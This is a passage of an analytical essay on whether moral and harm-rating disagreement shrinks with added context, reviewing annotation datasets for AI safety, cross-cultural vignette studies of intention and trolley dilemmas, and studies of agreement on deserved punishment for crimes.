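These effects are small, and some of the link may come from people's answering habits. A person who tends to choose high numbers will appear both more concerned about care and more easily offended. The researchers sorted people into six groups by their questionnaire answers, and one group contained those who had agreed most with all six kinds of concern. Some of them may simply tend to agree with statements. In the Sinosphere, people with higher care scores tended to give lower offensiveness ratings, which weakens a simple explanation based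 on moral values.

The study also tested whether regions differed because they understood "offensive" differently. Half of the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive language" and the others used their own. The F statistic, which compares differences between regions with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. The definition may have reduced the regional difference, but most of it remained.

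Raters from different regions may also have understood the comments differently. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" in about 6% of their answers, compared with only about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. People in the United States and Australia probably understood the English comments at least as well as people in China did, so they may have been more willing to admit confusion, or better able to notice that they had missed a reference. The researchers removed the "I do not understand" answers, but the data still included ratings from people who had misunderstood a comment without realizing it.

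Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just Who or What*, looked more closely at differences between individuals. Their dataset has about 4,000 sentences, each containing a potentially hateful word. For each sentence, three of the 48 raters judged whether the word was hateful. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.452. Whether a rater disagreed with the majority was more strongly associated with who the rater was (0.141) than with the sentence's length (0.064), on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one determines the other).

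The strongest association they found, 0.29, was between dissent and the combination of a particular rater with a particular kind of meaning, such as whether the word referred to someone's profession or ethnicity. They conclude that disagreement depends mainly on who is judging what. The figure overstates the association because this measure rises with the number of categories, and with 48 raters and about ten kinds of meaning, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.2. The result for sentence length is also weak evidence against the contextual claim, since a longer sentence may not contain the fact that raters lack.

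### Requests to AI systems and whole conversations

In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts (requests to an AI system) from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, accounted for about 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers also included combinations of traits. Liberal raters tended to see less harm in the prompts, whereas left-leaning raters in the Reddit experiment called more comments toxic. Which political group sees more harm therefore varies between studies, and the gap on a particular topic could be larger than the average gap.

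Traits explained only a small share of the disagreement, but the rest was not all random, because people had fairly stable standards that their age, politics or questionnaire answers did not fully capture. Li and colleagues also tested how well the AI model GPT-4.1 could predict a person's ratings of 50 prompts. Its average error was 19.6 points when it had that person's ratings of the other 100 prompts, and 25.4 points when it had the group's average ratings instead. Some of this stability again reflects how people use a scale, since a person who rarely gives ratings above 50 is easy to predict.

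In DICES-350, another dataset about AI safety, 123 raters saw 350 whole conversations between people and chatbots and judged whether the chatbot's response in each was safe. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied why these raters disagreed. For each rater, they trained a simple model to find which features of a conversation led that person to call the response unsafe. They then compared the rules the models learned with rules based on experts' labels.

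Some of the disagreement came from raters who misunderstood the task. They called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Other raters understood the task but thought changing the subject was not a good enough response to a harmful remark, a question the instructions left open.

The researchers also compared how demographic groups rated the same conversations. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called the suggestion unsafe, but raters with a high school education or less called it safe.

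These examples show that groups can reach different verdicts on the same conversation, but not how often they do. The researchers looked for rules that distinguished the groups and then found conversations that fit those rules. They also trained each group's model on the group's majority vote. If 51% of one group and 49% of another call a response unsafe, the majorities disagree even though the groups' ratings are almost identical. The percentage of each group that called a response unsafe would show whether the differences are large.

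### Why the full text may not be enough

A defender of the contextual claim can reply that even a whole conversation leaves out much of the situation. A rater who sees the suggestion of tea doesn't know whether the user has a mild cold or pneumonia. College-educated raters may have pictured a more serious illness. If so, the two groups may agree about how cautious a chatbot should be with a sick person.

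The reply is even stronger for single prompts. One prompt that divided raters in PLURIHARMS was a question about which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. A nurse might ask this to make a hospital ward safer, and someone in crisis might ask it for a very different reason. Raters didn't know who was asking or how the AI system would answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that prompts without responses don't fully capture the harms of real conversations. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how much disagreement would remain if people knew the whole situation.

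The reply can explain a gap between groups only if the groups fill in the missing details differently. This is plausible, because people's experiences affect what they imagine, but it needs testing. Researchers could tell both groups that the user has a mild cold, then repeat the test with a user who has pneumonia. If the gap in both versions is as large as it was when the illness was unspecified, different guesses about the illness did not cause it.

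Facts about the user would not settle every dispute about these conversations. Two raters may agree that the person arguing for a flat Earth is serious, and still disagree about whether a chatbot should correct the person or politely change the subject. With a clearer policy, they could know which answer to give. But as Oesterling and colleagues point out, clarifying a policy often means making a choice about values.

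## Moral vignettes that add detail across cultures

Psychologists and anthropologists use vignettes, short written scenarios whose details they can change one at a time. One version might say that a man hit a stranger in a market, and another might add that he had tripped. Researchers can present both versions in several societies to see whether the added detail brings the societies' average ratings closer together or pushes them apart.

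People in different cultures may disagree about how much a detail matters, so stating a missing detail could move their ratings apart, whereas the contextual claim predicts that it will bring them together. In an invented example, two societies both rate a harm 9 out of 10 for wrongness. When people learn that it was an accident, the average falls to 3 in one society but only to 7 in the other, leaving the societies four points apart.

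### How one detail can open or close a gap

Both societies in the example think an accident is less wrong than a deliberate harm, but they disagree about how much less. Let *a* be a society's rating of the bare act, and let *w* be the weight it gives to the detail, meaning the number of points by which the detail lowers the rating. For two societies,

gap with the detail = |(*a*₁ − *a*₂) − (*w*₁ − *w*₂)|

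The table adds two more invented cases.

| Case | Society 1 | Society 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bare rating, different weights | 9, then 3 | 9, then 7 | 0, then 4 |
| Different bare ratings, same weight | 9, then 6 | 7, then 4 | 2, then 2 |
| Different bare ratings, different weights | 9, then 4 | 6, then 4 | 3, then 0 |

A study may report that people in one society excuse accidents more than people in another. This alone doesn't show whether adding that detail increased disagreement between the societies, because the result also depends on how each rated the act without it. In the last case, the two societies give the accident different weight, but the gap between their ratings disappears once raters learn of it. The contextual claim could explain this if people in Society 2 had suspected an accident from the beginning and so had less reason to lower their ratings.

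### Time, distance and an authority's approval

For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) interviewed 237 adults from five small-scale societies in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, from the village of Storozhnitsa in western Ukraine, and from cities in California. Each person heard seven vignettes about serious wrongs, such as a man stealing a stranger's money, beating his wife without provocation, or bribing a witness so that an innocent person was punished.

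People first rated how bad each act was on a five-point scale. They then rated it again, assuming that a local authority figure had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

People largely agreed about the bare acts, rating them "bad" or "extremely bad" 95.2% of the time. Fessler and colleagues analyzed only these ratings. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval had the same effect in four societies, and in the other three the change was in the same direction but not significant. People generally still thought the acts were wrong.

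The size of the change varied by society. The Ukrainian villagers became much more lenient in all three contexts. Villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji changed their ratings only a little, and only for time and distance. The Californians fell between the two. The acts most affected by context also varied. Cheating a stranger in the market was one of the least affected acts in the Ukrainian village and among the Shuar of South America, but one of the most affected in California, on Yasawa and among the Tsimane' of South America.

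This resembles the invented example, in which societies agree about the bare act but disagree once details are added. But when nearly all the answers fall on two points of a five-point scale, the scale may hide differences in how strongly people condemn the act. Someone who answered "extremely bad" can change only toward leniency, so inconsistent answers would look like an effect of context. Asking the bare question twice would have shown how much answers change without added context.

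Participants may also have reported how people living long ago or far away would judge the act, instead of giving their own view. Fessler and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that it explains the results. People often idealize the past, so they should imagine their ancestors as stricter, yet participants in every society judged past acts less harshly. This reply is only partly convincing, because someone can believe both that earlier generations were more honest and that they tolerated wife-beating.

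An authority's approval is also ambiguous. It could suggest that the man had a good reason that the vignette left out, or just that the community tolerates such acts. People who interpreted the approval differently would no longer be judging the same situation.

### Intentions and excuses in ten societies

Whether a harm was intended is a more ordinary kind of context. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, 2016) studied how it affected the moral judgments of 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. The vignettes described a man hitting someone, poisoning a village well, taking another person's bag or eating a forbidden food.

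One version simply stated the act, and another said it was an accident, such as the man mistaking the bag for his own. Two other versions didn't mention intention but gave him either a motive (for example, he saw that the bag held expensive items) or a reason not to do it (he saw that it held nothing of value). Motive and intention had similar effects, so the researchers combined them.

People rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment, and how it would affect his reputation. Across all ten societies, the odds of a rating one point harsher were about five times higher if the man had acted deliberately or had a motive. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It was not significant overall among the Yasawans or the Himba, herders in Namibia.

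Intention also mattered more for some acts than for others. It multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for eating forbidden food. Societies differed most in the weight they gave intention for theft and hardly at all for forbidden food, which makes sense because almost nobody considered intention important there.

In a second set of vignettes, a man hit someone and had one of five possible excuses:

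- He was defending himself.
- He needed to get past the person to reach a bucket and put out a fire.
- He had a history of mental illness.
- He mistook a playful fight for a real one.
- He believed, unlike his community, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reviews the results. Self-defense and the fire reduced blame in every society, and in some places people praised the man for defending himself. Societies disagreed more about honest mistakes. People in Los Angeles excused them almost completely, but people in most other societies did not. In some societies, people judged a man who poisoned the well thinking the substance was safe as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as one who did it knowingly.

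Poisoning the well received the harshest ratings on average. If the societies judged deliberate poisoning similarly, learning that it was a mistake would have increased their disagreement, as in the invented example. The main results table doesn't establish whether this happened across all the acts, because it shows how much the effect of intention varied between societies but not whether the societies that were harshest about deliberate acts also gave intention the most weight.

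Family structure may be one way culture influences how much weight people give to intent. Barrett and Saxe describe a reanalysis by Curtin and colleagues (2020), which found that people in societies with closer kinship ties excused accidents and mistakes less. This is weak evidence that kinship ties are the cause, because the correlation covers only ten societies, which also differ in many other ways.

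Barrett and Saxe reject the idea that some cultures simply care less about intentions. They argue that the context of a judgment matters more than any general difference between cultures, because the variance due to combinations of society and act (0.64) was more than twice the variance due to combinations of society and intention (0.26). But the larger figure also measures disagreement between societies, which differed in how bad they considered one act compared with another. It supports the view that cultures don't differ along a single scale of concern for intentions, but it doesn't show that they agree once the context is fixed.

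Barrett and Saxe's other examples show how much the importance of intention can vary within one society. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet according to Barrett and Saxe, the same people distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and on purpose. Americans also disregard intention in some cases, such as speeding.

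### Accidents in Fiji and North America

In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues used larger samples to study how people judge accidents. They questioned 151 Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island, 219 Indo-Fijians (Fijians of Indian descent), and 561 people in Canada and the United States. Yasawans have a norm against speculating about what others are thinking. Indo-Fijians don't have this norm but, like Yasawans, place great importance on family and community, so the researchers could partly separate the norm's influence from that of a communal way of life.

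The vignettes combined good or bad intentions with good or bad outcomes, so they included deliberate harms, accidents, and failed attempts to do harm. People rated how bad the act was and how much reward or punishment the person who did it deserved, each on a scale from −2 to +2.

Every version gave information about what the person knew or wanted, so the deliberate-harm version only approximates one without that information. McNamara and colleagues reported how far apart the samples were on each version but did not calculate how the gaps changed. The table shows these changes by placing their figures side by side.

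| Samples compared | Gap in badness: deliberate, then accidental | Gap in punishment: deliberate, then accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans and North Americans | 0.01, then 0.37 | 0.69, then 0.70 |
| Yasawans and Indo-Fijians | 0.41, then 0.66 | 0.07, then 0.72 |
| Indo-Fijians and North Americans | 0.42, then 0.28 | 0.77, then 0.01 |

Yasawans and North Americans considered deliberate harm equally bad, but Yasawans considered accidents worse. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, though a smaller one. By contrast, Indo-Fijians wanted much more punishment than North Americans did for deliberate harm, but almost the same amount for accidents. Across the three samples, the largest gap in badness ratings rose from 0.42 for deliberate harm to 0.66 for accidents, while the largest gap in punishment ratings fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72.

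How much intention mattered depended on the question. Yasawans rated accidental harm 0.29 points less bad than deliberate harm, North Americans 0.66 points and Indo-Fijians 1.36. For punishment, the difference was 0.39 points for Yasawans, 0.40 for North Americans and 1.18 for Indo-Fijians. Yasawans gave accidents harsher punishment ratings than North Americans did, but they also rated deliberate harm more harshly by about the same amount, so the gap does not reflect a smaller allowance for accidents.

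McNamara and colleagues warn that some of these gaps may come from how people use the scale. If one group always answers half a point higher, its distance from the other groups changes, but the difference between its own ratings of accidents and deliberate harms stays the same. A group that avoids the ends of the scale is more of a problem, because it would seem to give every detail less weight than it does.

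A failed attempt had a different effect from an accident. When the person had meant to do harm but failed, all three groups wanted nearly the same punishment, with no gap larger than 0.09 points, but the largest gap in how bad they judged the act to be only fell from 0.42 to 0.39. Whether context reduces disagreement between societies can depend on both which detail researchers add and what they ask people to judge.

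People in different groups may also have pictured different events after hearing the same story. On average, Yasawans rated the accidents as neither clearly deliberate nor clearly accidental, more than a point further from "accidental" than the other two groups did. McNamara and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may doubt that people really commit accidents, since they believe that sorcery causes some illnesses and deaths. If so, part of the gap in badness ratings reflected different beliefs about what had happened, as the contextual claim would predict. Comparing only the people who believed the harm was accidental would show how much of the gap remained.

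Another experiment suggests that culture does not fix how much weight people give to intention. Before judging the vignettes, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them. After listing thoughts, Yasawans judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, reversing the order found in the main study. The task had given them no new facts about the vignettes. If thinking about thoughts can change how much weight people give to intention, some disagreement may come from what they are paying attention to.

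### Where societies agree

Societies can agree that a detail matters and still disagree widely about the verdict. Two judges might both think that provocation should shorten a prison sentence, but one might reduce it from ten years to nine and the other from ten to two. Much of the evidence for shared moral judgments across cultures is about which details matter rather than how much they matter.

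The best-known evidence comes from trolley problems. In one version, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by pulling a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, describe an online survey by Awad and colleagues (2020) in 42 countries. Overall, 81% of respondents accepted pulling the lever and 51% accepted pushing the man. Acceptance varied widely between countries, but people in all 42 were less willing to accept a sacrifice that involved physical contact or used someone as a means of saving the others.

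*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compares ratings from 327 Russians and 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants read 30 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five and rated each sacrifice from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The dilemmas formed 18 pairs, each differing in a single detail, so the ratings can be used to compare how much weight each group gave to these details.

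In every pair, the average difference went in the same direction for men and women in both samples, though some differences were too small to be significant. The researchers report results separately for men and women, and the table averages the two with equal weight.

| Detail that made the sacrifice less acceptable | Drop in Russian ratings | Drop in Western ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the death by acting instead of by not acting | 0.65 | 0.88 |
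| Using the victim as a means instead of causing a side effect | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Touching the victim | 0.54 | 0.48 |

On a seven-point scale, these weights are similar. Overall, the Western sample considered the sacrifices about 0.3 points more acceptable than the Russian sample did. By the same calculation, requiring an action would narrow this gap by about 0.24 points, while using the victim as a means would widen it by about 0.14 and physical contact by about 0.06. Some differences are larger than these averages. In one pair of dilemmas about a ship, acting instead of not acting lowered Western women's ratings by 1.06 points but Russian women's by only 0.03.

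Winking and Koster presented trolley problems in a village of Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. In their first study, 93.5% of people said they would pull the lever and 78.1% said they would push the man, a difference that was not significant. But the gap between the village and the 42-country averages seems to grow with the added detail, from about 12 percentage points for pulling the lever to 27 for pushing the man.

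The gap does not grow when measured in odds, though. In both the village and the 42-country averages, the odds of accepting pushing the man are about a quarter of the odds of accepting pulling the lever. The gap in percentage points is smaller for the lever partly because the village's figure can't go above 100%. Whether context widens the gap between two societies can therefore depend on whether researchers measure it in percentage points or in odds.

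The village also differed in which details mattered. In a second study, 120 people rated the decisions on a five-point scale. They rated pushing the man nearly as highly as pulling the lever (averages of 3.64 and 3.70). They also made no clear distinction between calling a man into the path of a truck and silently letting him walk into it. Winking and Koster note that an earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico also found no difference between acting and failing to act. The 42-country survey reached only people who could read a national language and use the internet, so the agreement it found may not extend to such communities.

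Some evidence of agreement comes from more ordinary situations. In *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*, Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) asked 25 hospital employees in Tehran to rate scenarios on 13 qualities, including harm, premeditation and moral appropriateness. The scenarios, such as lending money to a struggling musician, came from a set of 150 first used in the United States. Factor analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together, produced roughly the same three groups as in the American study: norm violation, intention and emotion.

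The study is evidence that people in Iran and the United States connect moral judgments with the same considerations. Despite its title, it didn't compare their verdicts on the scenarios. If every Iranian rating of moral appropriateness had been a point lower, the considerations would still have formed the same groups. The strength of the connections differed between the countries. Harm to others had a correlation-like score of 0.54 with the norm-violation group in Iran and 0.80 in the United States. Iranians may have connected harm less closely with breaking norms, or their ratings may have been noisier.

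Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, asked people what had influenced their choices in moral dilemmas. Speakers of all six languages ranked morality highest. Sacred values mattered more to Arabic and Hindi speakers, and politeness mattered more to Chinese speakers. These are people's own explanations, which may not match the effects a researcher would find by adding or removing each detail.

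### Translation, small samples and background assumptions

Translation can create apparent differences between societies. Yazdanpanah and colleagues had one translator put the scenarios into Farsi and another translate them back into English, but they still suspect that raters misunderstood "socialness," the one quality that did not fit the American pattern. It was supposed to mean that a situation involved other people, but the Farsi word may have suggested a sociable person.

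When an added detail changes the gap between societies, a mistranslation of the detail is a more likely explanation than a mistranslation of the act. If a word makes a theft sound worse than intended, it may raise the ratings of both the deliberate and the accidental version. But if the phrase for "by accident" suggests carelessness in one language, it will affect only the accidental version, and that society will seem to give intention less weight. Researchers can check for this by asking participants whether the person meant to do it, as McNamara and colleagues did.

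Many of the samples were also small. Barrett and colleagues had 66 participants on Yasawa and an average of about 28 in each of the other societies. Since each person heard four vignettes, a typical society had about 14 people judging each act with high intent and 14 with low intent. With so few, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance. The 151 Yasawans in the later study judged deliberate harm more severely than accidents, so it would be wrong to conclude that they ignore intention.

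The larger study also found differences that chance is unlikely to explain. The gap between Yasawans' and North Americans' badness ratings for accidents has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53 points. But the samples may not represent whole societies. Some of the North Americans were university students, and the Iranian raters all had university-level education.

Judgments can also vary considerably within a society. Among 47 people who took part in both rounds of Winking and Koster's first study, the share who would not sacrifice one person to save five rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Most of them judged a different dilemma the second time, so the increase doesn't measure how often they contradicted themselves. But this 19-point change is larger than the 12-point difference between the village and the 42-country average for pulling the lever.

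Differing background assumptions are a more serious objection, because people who hold them may have judged different situations. Barrett and Saxe give the example of communities where water is scarce. People there may consider it reckless to put any substance in a shared well, even for someone who thinks it is harmless. They could agree with people in Los Angeles that reasonable mistakes deserve forgiveness, but not consider this mistake reasonable.

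Winking and Koster describe a study by Sorokowski and colleagues in which the Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five. Sorokowski and colleagues attribute this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge, which is common in Yali culture. If they are right, the Yali considered the consequences of the sacrifice just as much as people who chose to save the five, but expected an additional consequence that the vignette didn't mention.

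Researchers could test these explanations by adding a detail to the vignettes, such as the village having plenty of other water or the dead man's family never finding out who was responsible. These studies did not include such versions, so some of the gaps in their results may come from missing context.

With such additions, people would still have to decide how careful someone should be before putting a substance in a well. Barrett and Saxe point out that people from the same population disagree about whether a mistake was reasonable even when they have the same information about why it happened. In comparable cases, American courts have also reached opposite conclusions about whether failing to take an uncommon precaution was negligent.

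## Cases described in full: everyday dilemmas, crimes and filmed events

Some cases give people more detail than a vignette does, such as a long story told by someone who took part, a photograph of the setting, or a film of the event. When people disagree about these cases, missing details are a less plausible cause.

### Everyday quarrels in one line and in full

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) collected moral judgments on both full stories and one-line actions. The 32,766 stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote in the comments, where they can blame the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody, or say they need more information.

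In one story, the author closed the door on a salesperson. Described in a single line, this sounds rude, and the author's friend thought it was. The full story also said that the author already had insurance and had first said "Sorry, not interested". All seven voters blamed the salesperson.

The researchers also turned the stories' titles into one-line actions and paired them at random. For each of 10,000 pairs, Mechanical Turk workers chose the less ethical action. In one pair, all five workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

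To measure disagreement, Lourie and colleagues estimated the best score that any prediction of people's verdicts could achieve. Even a perfect predictor, which knows exactly what share of people will choose each verdict, can't tell which verdict a particular person will choose. If *p*ⱼ is the share of people who choose verdict *j*, its expected score on an item is

−Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ

This measure is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the verdicts spread out. It averaged 0.742 for the stories and 0.498 for the pairs of actions. If workers split 80% to 20% on every pair, the average would be about 0.5, and two workers would disagree 32% of the time. If voters split 73%, 20% and 7% among three verdicts on every story, the average would be about 0.74, and two voters would disagree 42% of the time.

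The full stories have a higher disagreement score than the pairs of single lines, but they also allowed five verdicts rather than two, which leaves more room for disagreement. As a share of the highest possible score, disagreement is lower for the stories (46% of 1.609) than for the pairs (72% of 0.693).

The two sets differ in other ways too. The Reddit voters judged who was to blame for a quarrel, while the Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two unrelated actions was worse. As in Yu and colleagues' study, the researchers screened the workers by how well they agreed with others, which may have excluded people with unusual views. The Reddit voters chose which stories to comment on and could read other people's verdicts before giving their own. People may also be more likely to post a story when someone has already told them they were wrong, as the friend did in the story about the salesperson.

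The comparison therefore can't show whether the full story increased or reduced disagreement. A controlled experiment would give some raters only the title and others the whole story, and ask both groups who was in the wrong. Lourie and colleagues had the material for this experiment, but they aimed to train AI models to predict people's verdicts.

People who had read a whole story seldom said that they lacked information. They asked for more in only 2.1% of votes, or about 2.5% after allowing for errors in the software that extracted the votes. This is some evidence against the idea that voters were divided because the stories left too much out, but it is not conclusive, because people who fill in a gap confidently won't ask about it, and people who felt unable to judge may not have voted. Each story also gives only the author's side, so a voter who distrusts the author may picture a quite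 different quarrel from the one described.

Lourie and colleagues also tested whether a few hidden traits, such as how much a person cares about harm or fairness, could explain the disagreement. They asked 1,000 more workers to judge the same 20 pairs of actions, then fitted models in which each worker's answers depended on such traits. The models left much of the variation unexplained. This is evidence against the idea that raters fall into a few moral camps whose members judge every case alike. But much of the unexplained variation could come from carelessness, or from workers imagining different circumstances for each one-line action. Repeating the analysis with full stories would help show which.

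### Confident verdicts on divisive stories

Some full stories leave people both divided and certain. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, selected 135 stories from the same Reddit forum, averaging about 400 votes each. They sorted the verdicts into two groups, according to whether the voter considered the story's author at fault. In 105 stories, the minority side received 30% to 50% of the votes. The researchers deliberately chose many closely divided stories, so their dataset can't show how often a full story divides people.

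They then recruited 2,159 people, who each read two of the stories, gave a verdict on each and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. In 55% of the 4,318 judgments, the person chose the highest level of confidence from the start. If these participants divided roughly as the Reddit voters did, many of them were certain of opposite verdicts after reading the same story. In Judgment Sieve's terms, such stories have low ambiguity but high disagreement.

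Participants also seldom changed their minds without a reason. The control group judged each story again after a short, unrelated task, and only 5.3% of the time did a participant change the verdict or become less confident. On a story that splits people 70% to 30%, two randomly chosen people disagree 42% of the time, so momentary wavering can explain little of that disagreement. However, participants surely remembered their earlier answers, so the 5.3% figure may understate how much they waver.

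Before judging the story again, other participants learned how the Reddit vote had split but received no new facts or arguments about the quarrel. This raised the share of weakened judgments to 15.9%. The share was 27.3% among participants who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% among those in the majority.

In any study in which raters can see each other's verdicts, votes may converge because people follow the majority, and a researcher could mistake that for an effect of context. For the same reason, Reddit votes may understate how much people would disagree if they judged alone. Even so, most participants who learned they were outnumbered kept both their verdict and their confidence.

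### A picture as the setting

A photograph can supply details that a story leaves out, and it isn't told from one party's point of view. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) paired about 2,200 photographs with actions. As the title suggests, reading a book is fine on a sofa but wrong while driving. Five raters judged whether each action would be wrong, okay or physically impossible in the setting shown.

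| Verdicts the raters gave | Situations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 934 | 42% |
| Wrong and okay | 322 | 15% |
| Wrong and impossible | 351 | 16% |
| Okay and impossible | 376 | 17% |
| All three | about 230 | 10% |

Raters were divided on 58% of the situations even though they had all seen the same picture. As with the HateXplain texts, though, a situation counted as divided if just one of the five raters dissented. If each rater had a one-in-six chance of dissenting on each picture, all five would agree only 40% of the time.

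Opposite moral verdicts were less common, with at least one rater choosing "wrong" and another "okay" in about a quarter of the situations. In about three-quarters of the divided situations, at least one rater thought the action was impossible while another thought it was possible, so most of these disputes were at least partly about what someone could do in the scene. For example, one rater thought reading a book at a concert was rude, while others thought it was okay or impractical. "Impractical" is not the same as "physically impossible", so some raters may have interpreted the label more loosely than others.

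The raters probably disagreed more than the table suggests. Each rater wrote an explanation, which another worker marked "I agree" or "I do not agree". Han and colleagues kept only the judgments that the reviewer agreed with, about nine in ten. Reviewers were supposed to reject implausible explanations, but some may have rejected an explanation because they disagreed with the verdict. If this removed the only dissenting judgment about a situation, the raters would appear unanimous.

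The pictures may still have reduced disagreement, but nobody judged the actions without them. The situations were also unusual, because Han and colleagues used ChatGPT to invent actions that are normally fine but wrong in a particular setting, then found photographs to match the settings. Raters considered more than 70% of the situations okay or impossible, which suggests that many of the actions did not fit their pictures as intended.

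### Ranking crimes by the punishment they deserve

The strongest evidence that people agree about specific cases comes from criminal law. Robinson and Kurzban, in *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), challenged the common view among legal scholars that people disagree too much about deserved punishment for the law to be based on it. They asked people to rank 24 short crime scenarios by how much punishment the offender deserved. The scenarios included the theft of a clock radio from a car, a store clerk shortchanging a customer, and more serious violent crimes.

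They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. If *m* people rank *n* cases, each case receives a total rank, which is the sum of the ranks that people gave it. Let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

*S* is large when people agree, because some cases get very high totals and others very low ones. Random rankings give all the cases similar totals, which makes *S* small.

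For the crime scenarios, W was 0.95. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) compared this with results from other ranking tasks to show how high it is. The last column of the table converts each W into a rough estimate of how often two people would put the same two items in opposite orders, assuming many raters and bell-shaped distributions of their underlying judgments.

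| What people ranked | Kendall's W | Pairs that two people would order differently |
|---|---|---|
| 24 crimes, by deserved punishment | 0.95 | 10% |
| Groups of spots, by brightness | 0.95 | 10% |
| 8 travel destinations, by attractiveness | 0.52 | 32% |
| 20 leading economics journals, by quality | 0.095 | 47% |

People therefore agreed on these crimes about as well as they agree on brightness. But W depends on how far apart the items are. Almost everyone will rank a violent attack above the theft of a clock radio, whereas economists ranking the 20 leading journals are comparing items that are all near the top. A set of 24 similar thefts would be a harder test.

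People can also agree perfectly on a ranking and still disagree about what to do. Suppose one judge would give a shoplifter a fine, a burglar a year in prison and a murderer ten years, while another would give them one year, fifteen years and life. Their W is 1 because they rank the crimes in the same order. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, accepts that people agree on relative blame but not on specific sentences. He argues that each case's rank still leads to a specific sentence, because there are many distinguishable cases and only a limited number of meaningfully different punishments. This works only if people also agree on how steeply punishment should rise, since two judges who share a ranking and a maximum sentence may still disagree about whether a crime in the middle deserves two years or twenty.

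In one of the 24 scenarios, a customer takes food away from an all-you-can-eat buffet, against the restaurant's rules. *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (Robinson, Jones and Kurzban, 2010) reports that people largely agreed on how to rank this case against the others but disagreed about whether it should be a crime. A rater who has to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" also has to decide where to draw the line.

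Agreement was much lower in a second study, which covered offenses such as drunk driving, drug use, date rape, prostitution and bestiality. Between 22% and 23% of participants assigned no liability for marijuana use or prostitution, and 42% assigned none for bestiality, although the acts in all three scenarios were crimes at the time. All participants had read the same descriptions of these acts.

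### A core of agreement and how the researchers built it

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010), in *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, dispute how much the high agreement shows. Their first example is a person who could steal a wealthy passenger's bus ticket to avoid missing a best friend's wedding. Americans tend to focus on the theft, and Indians on the duty to the friend. Both groups presumably think stealing is wrong, but they disagree once they learn the reason for the theft, as the invented group did about the father who stole medicine for his daughter.

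Robinson and colleagues reply that they never claimed people agree about every theft. In their view, the wedding raises the separate question of whether a strong enough reason can justify an act that everyone considers wrong, and cultures differ in how much importance they give weddings. They add that people agree about the theft of a clock radio from a car because they roughly agree on what it is worth. Agreement will fall if the thief takes the ashes of the car owner's father, because people value ashes very differently.

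They also explain that they achieved such high agreement by writing the 24 scenarios "relying upon, and only upon," principles that they knew nearly everyone accepted. For example, harming a person is worse than damaging property, and causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. Agreement still wasn't guaranteed, because two people can accept both principles and disagree about whether a reckless injury is worse than deliberate damage to a house. But the study can't show how often people agree about crimes in general.

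Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) quote this explanation in *A Core of Agreement*, their closing reply. If the researchers left out whatever people dispute, the remaining agreement is weak evidence about the cases that divide them. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman accept that people everywhere may use much the same mental processes to judge crimes, but argue that the resulting judgments vary considerably between cultural groups.

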